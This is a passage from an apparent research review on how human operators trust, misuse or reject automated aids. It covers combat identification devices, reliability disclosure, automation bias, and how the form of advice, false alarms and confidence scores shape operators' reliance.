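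Other experiments suggest that people notice changes in an aid's reliability more readily than they notice how reliable it is. Dzindolet and colleagues describe work by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in which participants did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third task, monitoring. The automation was right a constant 87.5 per cent of the time for some participants and a constant 56.25 per cent for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants relied too heavily on the automation at both constant levels and monitored it more appropriately when its reliability varied. One explanation is that all of them began with similar trust and only the fluctuations made them suspicious. If so, a consistently mediocre aid may be more dangerous than one that is sometimes obviously bad.

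The factory operators had six hours with the same equipment and could see the plant respond to what they did. A gunner, by contrast, may use his device in earnest for the first time when a vehicle appears in his sight, and what he believes about it then comes mostly from other people.

### Disclosing reliability

If operators estimate reliability badly, the obvious remedy is to tell them how reliable the aid is. Research on alarms offers some precedent. People stop responding to an alarm that has often been false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss and others in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this effect.

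In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of telling users how reliable a combat identification aid is. They simulated equipment for soldiers on foot, in which a device on the rifle sends out a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with BCIS, the aid gives an "unknown" reading if there is no reply. The 24 participants decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, both with the aid and without it. The soldier was an enemy in 67 per cent of "unknown" readings in one condition and 80 per cent in another. The experimenters told half the participants these figures and left the other half to work them out from experience.

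A soldier should need stronger visual evidence to hold fire on an "unknown" contact when 80 per cent of such contacts are enemies than when 67 per cent are. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally serious errors, then at 67 per cent he should hold fire only if what he sees is at least twice as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. At 80 per cent, it should be at least four times as likely.

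To measure reliance, the researchers calculated each participant's cutoff from the proportions of enemies and friends that he shot. They compared it across conditions and with the best possible cutoff. A change in his cutoff across conditions shows that the aid affected him, which cannot be determined from a single shot. Comparing his cutoff with the best possible one shows whether he relied on the aid too much or too little.

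Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their cutoffs to it more appropriately than those who were not. Participants had difficulty estimating the reliability from their own experience with the aid.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability still did not know which "unknown" readings were wrong. A soldier who knows that a third of such readings come from friends still has to identify those friends by eye. A better-adjusted cutoff may also still not be the best one. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also knew their aid's reliability, yet they adjusted their cutoffs too little. Lack of information therefore only partly explains why people use aids poorly.

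Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted its feedback more relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not correlate significantly with their reliance. Bryant takes this as a sign that trust links belief to reliance. This is plausible, but 24 people are too few to establish it. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If belief correlated 0.5 with trust, trust correlated 0.5 with reliance, and belief affected reliance only through trust, belief and reliance would correlate at only 0.25, and the experiment would probably miss it.

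Bryant also describes two follow-up experiments from the same programme. One examined differences between simulated aids and real prototypes by varying how the user activated the aid and what form its feedback took. These changes generally did not affect reliance, but they changed how much participants trusted the feedback. Trust ratings collected on a mock-up may therefore not apply to the issued equipment. They may also not predict how people use it, since later work with military aviators found a gap between stated trust and behaviour.

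The other follow-up showed the aid's reliability on the display. In one version, a graphical element dimmed and degraded as the aid became less reliable. Participants who saw reliability in this form were better at telling friends from enemies. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the identification than when it showed the two separately. With this kind of display, soldiers don't have to remember a figure from a briefing, but someone still has to supply a figure that is correct at the time.

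### Why a tested figure may not hold

A figure such as "80 per cent of unknown contacts are enemies" depends on the proportion of hostile contacts in the area as well as on the device. It would be correct on a test range where half the contacts are hostile and a quarter of the friendly transponders fail to reply. In a sector where only one contact in ten is hostile, the same failure rate would give a figure of 31 per cent, and a soldier who remembers the 80 per cent from training will shoot far too readily.

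An instructor can avoid this by giving the failure rate among friendly transponders, which is one in four here. That rate still applies in the new sector if the equipment and its users stay the same, and the crew can combine it with the latest intelligence on who is in the area. It is harder to use than the figure for how often "unknown" means an enemy, so the commander's staff would need to do the calculation before the patrol sets out.

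The failure rate can change as well. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in a paper for a workshop on combat identification, warn against relying on technology alone because it may fail, be unavailable or be defeated by an adversary's technology. CSET notes that software that learns from data raises new concerns about appropriate trust because it can adapt to changing environments. If a system's behaviour changes after a test, the reliability measured in that test may no longer apply.

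Even an accurate test can leave much doubt about rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a device fails no more than once in a hundred uses, testers need about 300 consecutive trials without a failure. A soldier whose own device has given 20 readings, all correct, cannot rule out a failure rate of about 14 per cent with the same confidence.

Testing equipment is easier to arrange than testing the people who use it. The Canadian project planned a field evaluation of how soldiers make identification decisions but had to cancel it. Bryant explains that most field exercises serve particular training objectives, so their organisers are reluctant to make the changes an experiment would require. He looked into collecting data at Bold Quest Plus, an exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008, but the exercise did not allow direct measurement of the relevant human performance.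 The forward air controllers, who are key decision makers in identifying targets, were there to help run the exercise and produced no data. The project's findings therefore come largely from the laboratory, where its main tool was a simulation built on a commercial video game. Bryant values the control the game gives experimenters but acknowledges that it lacks realism.

### What an operator can learn in combat

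Operators could in principle correct a misleading figure from their own experience. In the laboratory they often learn at once whether the aid was right. After an engagement, a gunner may never learn what he hit, or may hear weeks later from an investigation. The errors he hears about are also not a fair sample of the errors the device makes, because what he finds out depends on what he did. If he gets "friend" and holds fire, and the vehicle drives away, he will probably never know whether it was an enemy with a captured transponder. If he fires on an "unknown" vehicle that turns out to be friendly, he is much more likely to hear about it.

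A gunner who doesn't learn the outcomes may judge the aid by how often it agrees with him, which is a poor test if the aid is more accurate than he is. Suppose that every contact is either a friend or an enemy, that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time and the gunner 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They will agree on 66 per cent of contacts. If he assumes that he is right whenever they disagree, he will conclude that the aid is only 66 per cent reliable, slightly worse than he is. In fact the aid is right in about 79 per cent of their disagreements, but if he never learns the outcomes, more experience will only make him more confident in his mistake.

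Agreement with the aid can also make an operator overconfident. If smoke distorts both the view through his sight and the image an automatic classifier analyses, he and the classifier may both mistake the same lorry for an armoured vehicle. He will then take the agreement as independent confirmation and become more confident in both the classifier and himself.

Bryant's project divided a soldier's identification work into preparing for the mission, carrying it out, taking action, and evaluating the action afterwards, when soldiers can correct their understanding and improve their skills. He found that identification technology supported monitoring and, to a lesser extent, action, but not preparation or learning afterwards. A device that stored each query and reply would help soldiers learn by letting their unit compare these records with the known positions of friendly forces, although the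 comparison would leave out contacts that nobody ever identified.

Before they make contact, crews can also query vehicles that they know to be friendly and count how many fail to reply, which gives them a current failure rate for the transponders around them. The check takes little effort and does not require anyone to judge a blurred shape. It does not show whether the enemy has captured a transponder, or what share of the contacts ahead will be hostile. An accurate count also will not change the behaviour of operators who know that the aid is better but still prefer to rely on themselves, so Beck and colleagues later tested training aimed at intent as well as appraisal.

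## Why operators reject an aid they know is better

Beck and colleagues identified intent errors, in which operators knowingly choose the worse option. These errors can lead to misuse, for example when a tired radar operator accepts a label he has good reason to doubt because checking it is a bother. Most of the experiments concern disuse, in which people turn down a machine after learning that it does better than they do. More information alone cannot correct an intent error, because the operator already knows which option is better and is choosing on other grounds.

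### Paid for one's own answers or the machine's

Dzindolet and colleagues studied such refusals with their photographs of Fort Sill. Students saw each slide for three-quarters of a second, said whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence. They saw the aid's answer only afterwards, so it could not influence theirs. After about 200 slides, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The experimenters then offered all the students 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly drawn trials. The students chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, then explained the choice in writing.

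Even among students who had learned that the aid was far better, 81 per cent chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Moes and others, in which 67 per cent of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Relying on the aid took no more effort than relying on themselves, so effort does not explain these choices.

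However, choosing to be paid for their own answers cost the students little. Suppose that a student made 46 errors in 200 trials and the aid made 23. Over ten trials, she could expect 7.7 correct answers of her own and 8.85 from the aid, a difference worth about 58 cents. If her errors and the aid's were independent, her own answers would earn her more about one time in six. She might give up 58 cents to be paid for her own work but be unwilling to give up any safety for it.

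The percentages may also include appraisal errors as well as intent errors. Some students wrote that they trusted themselves more than the aid. If they meant that they expected the aid to do worse, they had misjudged it, and their refusal was an appraisal error even though the experimenters had just shown them the scores. Both errors lead to the same choice, so the written reasons are the main evidence of which one a student made.

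### The reasons people gave

Some students had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did. In this group, 71 per cent justified relying on themselves by saying that they would not earn more by relying on the aid. They would have earned about the same either way, so their choice was not an error, but their reason does not explain why they preferred themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues infer that self-reliance gave the students a feeling of control, and cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's finding that people often behave illogically to keep an illusion of control. The students did not write this themselves, and habit or pride would explain the preference equally well.

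Some students did express a sense of duty. One wrote, "I would rather the amount of coupons I receive be based on my performance", and added that this seemed fairer. Nine of the students with an automated aid (17 per cent) gave this kind of reason, compared with 24 (44 per cent) of those who believed their aid was another person. Many of the latter may have objected to taking credit for somebody else's work, an objection that doesn't apply to a machine.

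Reluctance to use a machine can be part of a wider reluctance to accept help. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what the participants believed was another person. Participants heavily underused both advisers.

Soldiers would probably not share all of these motives. Nobody pays a gunner for each correct identification, and a crew that survives because of its identification device has not taken anything from anyone. Soldiers would still distrust the aid, perhaps more strongly, because a figure from a briefing is easier to doubt than a score they have just seen. They might also want to keep control because their own lives depend on the result. Military training does not completely remove the tendency to reject correct advice,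 since cadets also did so in an experiment.

A soldier's concern is responsibility for killing rather than fairness. A student who relied on the aid and lost had a few coupons fewer, but a gunner who destroys a friendly vehicle after an "unknown" reading has to answer for it to investigators and to himself. That responsibility could make him insist on identifying the vehicle himself, or it could make him follow the device, because he may find it easier to defend an engagement that followed the device's reading. The student experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

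### Feedback, training and rivalry

If people refuse aids for different reasons, a remedy for one reason may not address the others. In 2007 Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tested two remedies, separately and together. They used performance feedback to reduce appraisal errors, in which operators misjudge how they compare with the aid, and scenario training to reduce intent errors, in which operators judge this correctly but don't act on it.

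An invented example shows why it makes sense to test feedback and training together. Out of 100 operators with a superior aid, 20 use it, 50 refuse it although they know it is better, and 30 refuse it because they wrongly think they are better themselves. Perfect feedback would correct the 30, but if 20 of them would also rather rely on themselves, those 20 would still refuse, and disuse would fall only from 80 operators to 70. Training that persuaded all 100 to follow whichever source they believed was better would win over the 50, but the 30 would still refuse because of their mistaken belief. Feedback and training together would eliminate disuse.

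A trainer who tried only feedback in this example might see little change and conclude that the operators had not believed the figures, but repeating them would achieve nothing. The example also shows how two findings from Dzindolet's group can both be true. Feedback on the aid's superior performance reduced disuse in one experiment, but in another, most students who had received such feedback still chose their own decisions over the aid's.

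In 2009 Beck, McKinney, Dzindolet and Pierce examined competition between human and machine as a source of intent errors. Someone who sees the aid as a rival has to admit that it is better to use it, so feedback that the aid is outperforming them could strengthen their motive to refuse it. The reward-choice procedure might itself encourage this rivalry, because the experimenters show the student two scores and ask them to pick one. But rivalry with machines can hardly be the whole explanation, because Merritt and colleagues' participants also neglected advice they thought came from a human.

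If rivalry does matter, instructors could avoid comparing an aid's accuracy with the trainee's. They could instead tell trainees how often crews like theirs hit friendly vehicles when using the aid and when working without it. Trainees would still learn that the aid helps, but the better result would be that of a crew using it.

Cornelius, whose thesis Beck supervised, looked for intent errors in simulated firing decisions. Some participants worked alone, while others could use advice from a machine that was always right. Correct decisions earned zero, three or six credit points, depending on the group. Participants with the machine made fewer errors. They were also faster than those working alone when they made the right decision about using the machine, but slower when they made the wrong one.

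Because the machine was always right, participants could go wrong only by going against it. If they believed it was infallible, these were intent errors. The wrong decisions also took longer. A gunner who hesitated before overruling a good aid would be exposed to attack for longer and still be more likely to misidentify the target. The delay does not prove that thinking for longer caused participants to reject the advice. They may have hesitated because the target was hard to judge or because what they saw contradicted the advice.

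The number of credit points had no significant effect on any measure. This is weak evidence about stakes, since six credit points matter far less than a life, but it does not support the idea that people use an aid better once something depends on the result.

### Effort, stakes and the prediction about combat

The Army framework of 2001 treats stakes as one of several influences on how hard an operator works. Dzindolet and colleagues took this part of the framework from research on why people work less hard in groups, particularly the psychologist James Shepperd's expectancy-value theory. According to the theory, people make an effort if they think the group needs it to succeed and the group's success will bring them something worth the effort.

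Whether people feel needed depends partly on how hard the task seems. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, participants listed as many uses as they could for an object, either alone or in groups of nine. Group members produced fewer ideas than people working alone when the object was a knife, which is easy, but not when it was a detached doorknob, which is harder. By analogy, an operator would probably leave more to the aid when the task looks easy.

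Effort also falls when success seems unlikely to bring any reward. Shepperd gave some participants a 7 in 10 chance of a reward if their group did well and others a 1 in 200 chance. Those with the lower odds performed worse, even though they optimistically put their chances at about 1 in 4. Dzindolet and colleagues apply this to the battlefield, where many soldiers work with computers at once. A soldier who thinks the outcome does not depend on his own post may make little effort there.

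Workload and fatigue make effort more demanding. In flight-simulation research by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people relied too heavily on automated monitoring when they also had two manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. Dzindolet and colleagues expect fatigue and boredom to have similar effects. An operator in any of these conditions will tend to let the automation do the work, which is sensible unless the aid is poor, in which case it is misuse.

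High stakes should have the opposite effect, so Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that disuse may outweigh misuse in combat. They even suggested that people so highly motivated might not misuse automation at all. The Gulf War soldiers who switched their systems off are evidence for the prediction only if the systems were worth using. If the systems were giving constant false alarms, the soldiers may have been right to switch them off, and that would not be disuse.

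The prediction depends on a motivated operator putting his extra effort into replacing the aid. He could instead put it into checking the aid's advice, which should reduce misuse without causing disuse. The prediction also depends on him having enough time and evidence for the effort to help, and a gunner with two seconds left and a blurred image cannot see much more by trying harder. Finally, the result has to be important enough to outweigh the burden of working for it, and combat also increases that burden by exhausting operators and giving them more to do at once.

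In the same report, Dzindolet and colleagues also predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have *reduced* disuse in the reward-choice experiments, which appears to contradict the prediction above. The two predictions are compatible if they concern different decisions. A student choosing between two finished sets of answers has no more work to do, so higher stakes only increase the loss from choosing the weaker set. A gunner with a vehicle in his sight can respond to higher stakes by looking harder, which may lead him to rely less on the device. But he also has more to lose by trusting the weaker source, so we can't tell from the framework alone whether danger will increase disuse.

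There is also evidence that high stakes can encourage operators to defer to automation. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review of research on how people interact with automation, reports that automation bias and complacency tend to increase when workload and consequences are high, and that users in such settings often consciously decide to rely on imperfect automation. One explanation is shared responsibility. Dzindolet and colleagues describe how a person working with a machine may feel less responsible for the outcome, as members of a group do. Sharing responsibility may be more attractive when the possible outcome is worse.

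American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents these losses as a case of bias towards the system. They are evidence against the suggestion that misuse disappears in combat, but it would be no safer to predict that combat always produces misuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence the use of automation, but that these factors interact, and that people differ so much that their behaviour is hard to predict. The same crew might well reject a good aid when rested, with a clear view and time to look, and defer to a bad one after two nights without sleep.

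### When refusal is not an error

Researchers can call a refusal an error only after deciding what the operator should have been trying to achieve. In most of these experiments, the aim is to give as many correct answers as possible. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, measures disuse as the percentage of correct cues that a user rejects, so an ideal user would reject none. In one version of the photograph task, Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that overlooking a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious errors. Treating the two errors as equal is reasonable when searching photographs, but not when deciding whether to kill someone.

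Suppose an aid marks 100 people as hostile, of whom 95 are enemies and 5 are civilians. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes five errors, all of them attacks on civilians. A second officer rejects any recommendation when he cannot confirm the identification himself. He rejects 20, which concern 16 enemies and 4 civilians, so he makes 17 errors by letting 16 enemies go and attacking one civilian. If he knew beforehand that the aid would be right more often than he would, a researcher who scored only accuracy would record an intent error. But he spared four civilians whom the first officer attacked, and he chose better if killing a civilian is more than four times as bad as letting an enemy go.

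The law can also require an officer to hold back. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An officer who refuses to attack until he has made a feasible check is following that rule, even if the aid turns out to have been right. He may still use automation, since an accurate aid can be part of the verification, and the rule requires less checking under fire because less is feasible. Scoring officers by accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, because an officer who approves a correct recommendation without making a check he had time for gets full marks, although he may have neglected a legal duty.

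Moral reasons do not excuse every refusal. The second officer spared civilians because the recommendations he rejected were mostly the mistaken ones. If he had rejected 20 at random, he could have expected to spare one civilian and let 19 enemies go, which is much harder to justify. Moral caution is also a much better reason to hold fire than to open fire. A gunner who fires on a vehicle despite a "friend" reading, because he wants to make the decision himself, is endangering friendly soldiers. But holding fire can also endanger his crew if the vehicle is hostile.

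Some operators might refuse to kill on a machine's recommendation, however accurate it was. They object to making the decision that way, so showing them that the machine is accurate does not address their objection. Anyone who calls them mistaken has to argue that accuracy matters more than whatever they are trying to protect.

Experimenters could separate such refusals from real intent errors by asking participants, before they choose, which source they expect to be more accurate and which outcomes they most want to avoid. A participant who expects the aid to be more accurate, cares only about the number of correct answers and still relies on himself has made an intent error. If he most wants to avoid shooting a civilian, the experimenters would have to count the civilians each option puts at risk before calling his choice a mistake.

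## How the form of the advice changes its use

In the Fort Sill payment experiments, the students who turned down a better aid had seen its answer to each photograph only after giving their own. When students in a companion experiment saw the aid's answer first, misuse appeared to outweigh disuse. Designers can change when an operator sees the advice and what it contains without making the aid more accurate. They can also move the threshold for a warning to trade false alarms against missed threats.

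### When the operator sees the advice

In the companion experiment, described in Dzindolet and colleagues' Army report, students saw the same kind of slides, again for three-quarters of a second each, and about half the slides contained a soldier. The aid, a contrast detector, displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students then had as long as they liked to answer, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

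The researchers used the answers and ratings to calculate an error score, the chance that a student would think a soldier was more likely to be in an empty slide than in a slide that had one. Guessing gives a score of .50. The students scored .27 on slides where the detector was wrong and .13 on slides where it was right, and the same pattern appeared at all three levels of accuracy. The researchers concluded that automation bias led the students to misuse the detector more than they disused it. In the payment experiments, the advice came too late to act as a shortcut, and the students disused it instead.

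There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion. A student who copied every answer would have erred on every slide where the detector was wrong and on none where it was right, so the students were clearly also judging the slides themselves. Some slides were harder than others, and if the detector failed mostly on those, students would have done worse on them even without advice. Suppose a student working alone errs on 5 per cent of 100 easy slides and 35 per cent of 100 hard ones, and the detector is wrong on 10 of the easy slides and 40 of the hard ones. If she ignores the detector, she will still err on 29 per cent of the slides where it is wrong and 17 per cent of those where it is right. Experimenters can rule this out by spreading the aid's errors evenly over easy and hard slides, or by having another group judge the same slides unaided.

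The scores suggest that students with the best detector relied on it too little, not too much. If we treat .27 and .13 as ordinary error rates, these students erred on about 14 per cent of slides, but would have erred on only 10 per cent by copying the detector. Students with the 60 per cent detector would have erred on 40 per cent of slides by copying it, and did much better by using their own judgment.

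The two procedures also measured different choices. When the advice came first, the researchers measured how much it affected each answer. When it came afterwards, they recorded a single choice at the end of the session between two complete sets of answers. A student could let the detector sway her on every slide and still prefer to be paid for answers she thought of as her own. A fairer test of order would give both groups the same task. One group would see the advice before answering, while the other would answer first, then see the advice and could revise.

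The students also answered after the slides had disappeared, so the detector could not have kept them from looking for more evidence, as happens in automation bias. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy that is a clearer case of automation bias, because its pilots could work out alternative routes on screen. Many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

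People do not always follow advice, even when they see it in time to use it. Some of Cornelius's participants went against a machine that was always right, although they could consult it while deciding whether to fire. The order of the advice can therefore explain only part of misuse and disuse.

There is still a good argument for having operators form their own opinion first if they have time. Suppose again that a gunner is right about 70 per cent of contacts and his aid about 90 per cent, with independent errors. They agree on 66 contacts out of 100 and are both right about 63 of those, or 95 per cent. He can save his checks for the 34 on which they disagree. If he sees the aid's answer first and it influences how he interprets a blurred shape, they will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

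BCIS comes close to this order, because the gunner already has the vehicle in his sight when he gets a reading. An officer reviewing proposals from a decision-support system usually sees the machine's conclusion first. To form an independent opinion, he would have to study the imagery with the proposal hidden, which takes longer.

### Status information and recommendations

An aid can report that a radar signature matches a certain type of aircraft and leave the operator to decide what to do, or it can recommend engaging. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that a machine can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Researchers often call the first two stages information automation and the last two decision automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman,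 Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which has relatively high automation in the first three stages but leaves a person in control of the final action.

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had participants identify and engage targets in a simulated air-defence task, using an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some participants received status information about each target, while others received a recommendation about its identity. The aid's errors did more damage when participants received a recommendation.

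Sarter and Schroeder found a similar difference among pilots in 2001. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, and the two call for different responses. One aid reported where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that both aids led to more correct decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid, and the aid that made recommendations caused the greater harm. Pilots often followed wrong advice even though the aircraft's movements contradicted it.

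Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a fuller test with a simulated command post. Their 18 participants used a map of enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The display also had a separate window for communications.

The researchers compared four aids. The information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with facts such as the distances between them, but left the choice to the participant. The other three made recommendations. One ranked every possible pairing, another gave the best three, and the last gave only the best. The aids were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

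When the advice was right, all the aids made decisions more accurate. The information aid helped least, followed by the ranked list, the top three and the single best choice, which helped most. Correct recommendations also significantly reduced decision times. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation. The information aid caused no such loss at 80 per cent reliability, but at 60 per cent its errors also lowered accuracy.

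Wrong recommendations did more harm when the aid was usually right. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation. The more reliable an aid is, the less often its user sees it fail, and the more likely the user is to accept a wrong recommendation without checking. They suggest that an information aid does less harm because its user can still see the underlying data and has to work out the value of each option. Someone given a recommendation may never consider options the aid left out.

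They conclude that decision automation in high-risk work should stay at a moderate level, leaving room for the operator's judgment, unless the aid is almost perfectly reliable. Whether this is right depends on how often the aid fails and how much harm its failures do. Suppose, as an invented example, that operators given correct advice make the right decision 85 per cent of the time when it comes as status information and 95 per cent when it comes as a recommendation. When the advice is wrong, they decide correctly 70 per cent of the time with status information and 40 per cent with a recommendation.

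| Aid's reliability | Right decisions with status information | Right decisions with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 79% | 73% |
| **80%** | 82% | 84% |
| **95%** | 84% | 92% |

Recommendations are better on average than status information when the aid is right more than 75 per cent of the time, even though they do far more harm when the aid is wrong. But if mistakes made on wrong advice are twice as serious as other mistakes, perhaps because they more often mean firing on friendly forces, status information is still better when the aid is right 80 per cent of the time.

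A recommendation is also more useful if it saves time. If a tank crew has a 10 per cent chance of being hit each second, deciding two seconds sooner avoids a 19 per cent chance of losing the vehicle, which could easily outweigh a small loss of accuracy. Rovira and colleagues' participants were under no such threat, so their results cannot show whether the time saved would outweigh the lost accuracy for a crew in danger.

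Manzey and colleagues' own experiment does not fit the pattern of the earlier studies. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, which could develop any of nine faults. One aid diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and a third carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload. But the students showed automation bias with all three aids, and the bias did not depend on how much of the work the aid took over.

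This may be because all three aids gave a diagnosis. A student who accepted a wrong diagnosis had already made an error before receiving any repair recommendation. To check most diagnoses, students had to open two to four instrument readings, each visible for only ten seconds. Sarter and Schroeder's status aid also gave a diagnosis, and its errors also misled people. Rovira's information aid, by contrast, mainly supplied facts that participants still had to weigh.

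Whether the operator sees the evidence for a conclusion may matter more than whether the advice mentions an action. "Radar signature matches type X" is already a conclusion. If an operator has orders to engage type X, that report leaves him little more to decide than "engage" would. If he can also see how closely the signature matches and which friendly types have similar ones, he has some basis for disagreeing.

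An "unknown" reading from BCIS becomes advice to fire only when the crew applies its own rule for interpreting it. If designers replaced "unknown" with "hostile", they would build that rule into the display, and a gunner would find it harder to remember that the target might be a friendly vehicle whose transponder had failed.

### False alarms and misses

Two aids can be equally accurate overall and still warrant different treatment. Suppose each monitors 100 contacts, 50 of which are threats, and classifies 80 correctly. One could flag every threat but raise 20 false alarms, while the other raises no false alarms but misses 20 threats.

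| | When it raises an alarm | When it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid with false alarms** | Right 50 times out of 70 | Right 30 times out of 30 |
| **Aid with misses** | Right 30 times out of 30 | Right 50 times out of 70 |

If an aid often gives false alarms but rarely misses a threat, an operator should check its alarms and trust its silence. If it often misses threats but rarely gives false alarms, the operator should trust its alarms and keep checking for threats when it is silent. In work published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on alarms, from reliance, which is trusting silence. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because an operator can learn about them only when there is an alarm. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they happen during silence.

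Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested in 2007 whether compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent) are separate. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. They interrupt the operator needlessly, whereas an operator who relies on the aid's silence may never find out about a miss.

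Misses may sometimes do more harm than false alarms. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found a marginal trend for controllers to do somewhat worse when their aid was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms. Both kinds of imperfect automation left controllers more confident that they could do the work without it. Which kind of error does more harm probably depends on how easily operators can spot a missed event themselves and how much else they have to do.

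In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) studied how such responses develop over time. Participants steered a simulated farm vehicle by hand while an imperfect warning system helped them avoid collisions. Sanchez uses "reliance" for responses to both alarms and silence, so his results do not correspond directly to Meyer's terms. Participants developed different response patterns depending on whether the system was prone to false alarms or misses, and these patterns differed between alarms and silence. Older participants also adjusted, but more slowly.

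Participants who had operated farm vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms than those who had not. Sanchez also varied whether the errors came throughout the session, in its first half or in its second half. The more recent the errors, the less participants trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it was. A crew whose identification device failed this morning may therefore rate it lower than a crew whose device failed just as often last week.

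For a gunner using BCIS, an "unknown" reading works like an alarm, and a "friend" reading works like the absence of one. If friendly transponders often fail, he will learn to check "unknown" contacts before firing. If the enemy uses captured transponders, the gunner may come to doubt "friend" readings and fire on friendly vehicles.

Dixon and colleagues' results suggest that failed transponders could also have the second effect. After enough "unknown" readings from friendly vehicles, a gunner may lose confidence in the whole device and doubt its "friend" readings too, although the failures have not made those readings less reliable. Nobody has shown this with BCIS crews, and a tracking task is very different from a tank engagement, but trainers could warn crews against this mistake.

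Designers of military sensors often accept many false alarms to avoid missing a threat. Automated recognition systems therefore typically have a low threshold for reporting a target, as Knocton explains in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, a study of underwater mine detection. When Knocton did not tell participants the false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms significantly affected how readily they reported a mine. Participants who knew the rate trusted the system more and were more consistent in how readily they reported mines. This consistency lets a commander predict how an operator and an aid will perform together, but it does not show that participants got better at picking out the real mines.

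### Confidence scores and explanations

Unlike a false-alarm rate, which describes an aid in general, a confidence score applies to a single piece of advice. Many AI systems can attach a score to each classification, and some can also show which features of an image contributed to the classification. Designers hope this information will help people reject bad advice and accept good advice.

A score can do this only if it is higher when the aid is right than when it is wrong. Even then, it may not change what the operator should do. It does if, for example, the aid is right about 95 per cent of the contacts in the half it scores high and 65 per cent of the rest, while the gunner is right about 75 per cent of both groups. He should then follow the aid when the score is high and his own judgment when it is low. He will be right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the aid alone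 and 75 per cent for the gunner alone.

Now suppose that contacts that are hard for the aid are also hard for the gunner, so that he judges 85 per cent of the high-scoring group correctly but only 60 per cent of the low-scoring group. The aid is more accurate than he is in both groups. If he follows his own judgment when the score is low, he is disusing the aid and will be right 77.5 per cent of the time instead of 80. A low score should then prompt him to look for more evidence, if he has time, rather than substitute his own guess.

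Showing pilots how confident an automated aid was in its advice helped them in at least one demanding simulation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave two groups of 15 instructor pilots an aid for dealing with icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also received updates on how confident it was in its current advice. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, was more likely to reverse an initial response that was not working, and judged the aid's accuracy better.

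Warnings can carry similar information without a number. A likelihood alert has several levels, so a probable threat looks or sounds different from a possible one. An operator can then respond to the strongest warnings at once and check the weaker ones if he has time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of imperfect traffic warnings in the cockpit, called for more research on whether such alerts help. They would also have to work in combat, where a decoy designed to resemble a tank could trigger a strong warning.

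The evidence on explanations is less encouraging. Dzindolet's group found that explaining why their contrast detector might err increased people's reliance on it, even when that reliance was unwarranted. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the system's individual answers made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. People did better with the system's help than alone, but the explanations did not improve their performance further.

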